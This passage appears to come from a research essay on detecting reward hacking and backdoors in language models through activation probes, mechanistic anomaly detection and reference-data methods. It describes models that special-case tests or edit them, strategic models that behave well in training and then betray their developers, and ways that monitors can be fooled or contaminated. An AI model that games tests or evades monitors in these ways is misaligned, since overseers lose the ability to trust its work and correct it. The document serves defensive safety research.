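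The probe could have relied on the code itself, since a lookup table is recognizable no matter how routinely the model writes one. Another comparison by Jiang and colleagues kept the code constant by running the same 319 programs through the original model and 71 trained versions. They translated the activations into words and measured how the words differed between hacks and honest programs. When they read the activations over the code, the difference in the trained versions had an average cosine of 0.95 with the difference in the original model. When they instead asked whether the response was truthful and read the activation at the answer, the cosine was only 0.61.

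Trained models therefore seem to process the text of a hack much as the original model did, while their representation of whether they answered truthfully changes more. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first figure averages over hundreds of tokens and the second uses only one. The comparison also concerns how models read existing hacks rather than what leads them to write new ones.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao fine-tuned versions of Falcon, Llama and Qwen models on data containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples, with ordinary instructions making up the rest. They trained their monitor only on versions fine-tuned with 0% or 100% reward-hacking examples. The monitor's average hacking score rose gradually with the share of hacking data, though the rise levelled off in Qwen.

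An average can rise gradually even if individual answers fall into two distinct groups, so this doesn't by itself show a continuum. Suppose honest answers score 0.1 and hacks score 0.9. A model that hacks half the time will average 0.5, and so will a model whose answers all score 0.5. The distribution of scores within each version would distinguish these cases.

The monitor's training labels recorded which version of the model wrote an answer, not whether that answer was a hack. The monitor may therefore partly detect general effects of fine-tuning on hacking data, which could also appear in honest answers. Wilhelm and colleagues compared the monitor's decisions with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers and found that they often agreed. But if 90% of a version's answers are hacks, a monitor that flags every answer from that version will agree with a perfect judge 90% of the time. Such a monitor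 could warn developers that a model has started to hack, but it would be much less useful for finding the honest answers.

### Harmless novelty and usual reasons

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, raises two objections in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that apply even with clean reference data. The first is that harmless events can also happen for unusual reasons. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, though nobody in the reference data ever used nanobots. The AI destroys the swarm with its own nanobots, and the diamond falls back into place. The cameras correctly show that the diamond is there, but no reference example covers how it came to be there.

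Matolcsi doubts that any boundary would classify this as normal and camera tampering as anomalous. Others at ARC agreed that such strange cases would cause false alarms, but expected them to be rarer than Matolcsi did. He expected an alarm whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. Nobody can settle the disagreement without a working algorithm. The same problem would arise if a coding model learned an honest method that was missing from the reference data.

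One reply is to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of a hack. This works if the reference data cover enough ordinary cases and someone can verify the flagged outputs, but it doesn't help much if nearly every new method sets off an alarm.

ARC's more ambitious reply relies on tampering being fragile. Removing half of an honest AI's actions may let the robber get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. Doing the same to a tampering AI may leave one camera showing the diamond while another shows an empty vault. Disagreement between the cameras would therefore reveal tampering, even if the method was new.

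Matolcsi thinks this idea is clever but sees several problems. There is no concrete method for connecting it to ARC's explanations, and the number of possible subsets doubles with each action, reaching about a trillion at 40 actions. An AI could also hire people to tamper with all the cameras. Removing part of the hiring might then stop the whole scheme and leave nothing inconsistent. And if an honest AI is defending the cameras against a robber, removing half the defence would make the AI look guilty. ARC had no solution to this last problem.

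Fragility is also an unreliable sign of special-casing. A median shouldn't depend on the order of the list, so different answers for `[3, 1, 2]` and `[1, 3, 2]` are inconsistent. Removing an entry from a lookup table could cause this, but so could removing the sorting step from the general solution, which would then return 1 and 3. Fragility is a more reliable sign of edited tests, because a model that changes one copy of the tests but not another will leave two graders that give different results.

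The second objection is that a strategic model may act for the same reason in training and afterwards. If it behaves well in training because that helps it gain power later, and then betrays its developers because that now helps it gain power, the same broad description of its reason fits both. Using a narrower description might catch the betrayal, but would probably also flag more harmless events. The model may even have done small harmful things during training, so that the betrayal isn't entirely new. Matolcsi doubts that a training set could be diverse enough to cover normal behaviour while containing no misbehaviour.

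The best reply is that an explanation should cover more than the model's goal. A model that wants power also needs to judge whether a betrayal would succeed, and in the reference data it always concluded that one would not. Mark Xu's reply about the AI that checks the date uses the same reasoning.

This reply works less well for a model that habitually hacks rewards. Such a model might always look for the easiest way to pass, solving problems honestly when the tests are thorough and special-casing when they are weak. An explanation based only on thorough tests would fail on weak ones. But if the reference data already include many hacks on weak tests, both behaviors count as normal, and a more detailed explanation will describe them without flagging either.

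ARC also studied an easier problem called safe distillation, which defines normal behaviour without examples. A slow, trusted model supplies the right answer, and a detector has to flag when a faster, untrusted model's answer differs from it, without running the slow model. This avoids contamination because the right answer doesn't depend on how often the fast model cheats. However, Matolcsi doubts that this makes detection much easier. An exhaustive search and a strong chess program may choose the same move, but it is hard to imagine matching the program's activations to parts of the search.

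### Where a clean reference could come from

Each practical remedy adds some knowledge of the intended task. One option is to take reference data from a checkpoint saved before the model began to hack. Finding that point requires checking programs more thoroughly than the reward does. Even an early checkpoint may already hack, since Wu and Tang's models overwrote their test function from the first steps, although some of those attempts look honest. A detector based on an early checkpoint would also treat every honest skill the model learned later as new.

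*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) proposes a way to deal with harmless changes. It trains a reference model to copy the suspect model's activations on a set of N prompts that don't trigger the hidden behaviour:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\left\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\rVert^2$$

Here x is a prompt, l is a layer and θ is the reference model's weights. The reference model learns the suspect model's ordinary behavior but isn't trained on its hidden behavior. A large remaining difference on a new prompt suggests that the suspect is doing something it didn't do on the training prompts.

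This approach suits a backdoor, which stays inactive without its trigger. A model that habitually hacks may do so on any problem with weak tests, and if the prompts include such problems, the reference will learn to copy the hacks. Using only problems with thorough tests might avoid this, but someone has to write those tests. A simple habit such as printing a success message could also carry over to these problems, even though it earns no reward there.

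A second option is to collect trusted examples that someone has checked, which doesn't require the whole model to be clean. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests how well such examples account for a new output. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the model's loss, a measure of error, on the new output and on the trusted examples. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should tend to rise and fall together, so a low average correlation with the trusted examples is a warning sign.

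The method detected several kinds of backdoor in language models with AUCs of at least 0.98, including in models built to disguise their activations. Backdoors are easier to detect than habitual hacks, though. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that an anomalous mechanism tends to use weight changes that have little effect on trusted outputs. If the trusted set contains hacks, the weight changes used for hacking will affect some of the trusted outputs, so the argument no longer applies.

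The effect of a few hacks in the trusted set depends on how the detector combines the correlations. Suppose two outputs have a correlation of 0.8 if they come from the same mechanism and 0.1 if they don't. With 10% hacks in the trusted set, a new hack has an average correlation of 0.17 with the set, compared with 0.73 for a new honest attempt. The two averages are equal when hacks make up 50% of the set, and beyond that honest attempts look more suspicious. For images, the method worked better when it averaged within each class and used the highest average. If the hacks formed a class of their own, a new hack would then score 0.8, the same as an honest attempt, even if that class was small.

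Trusted examples also tend to be easier than the cases that matter, because people can check easy problems more reliably. The quirky-model experiments tested whether anomaly detection carries over from easy to hard questions, with mixed results. It could carry over less well for a coding model that solves easy problems honestly and hacks hard ones, because an honest solution to a hard problem might look as unusual as a hack.

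The third option is to label a few hacks directly. In the example with averages of 0 and 4, one labelled hack would usually be enough to tell which cluster was which, but real models need more. Jiang and colleagues trained one set of probes with 294 labelled hacks and got an AUC of 0.94 on problems with editable tests, compared with 0.98 with all 11,003. Each label requires a judgement about what the task was and whether the program attempted it.

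Anomaly detection was originally meant to catch hacks that nobody had thought of, and relying on labels sacrifices some of that ability. For instance, some of Jiang and colleagues' probes were trained on test tampering and were poor at detecting special-casing. Models may also learn to evade any monitor that affects their training.

Labels could help anomaly detection by allowing a classifier to remove hacks from the reference data. In the earlier example, if 10% of the reference data are hacks and the classifier removes everything above a cut-off of 2, hacks make up only about 0.3% of what remains. A detector using the remaining data might then flag a new kind of hack, unless the model was already using it often before anyone labelled an example.
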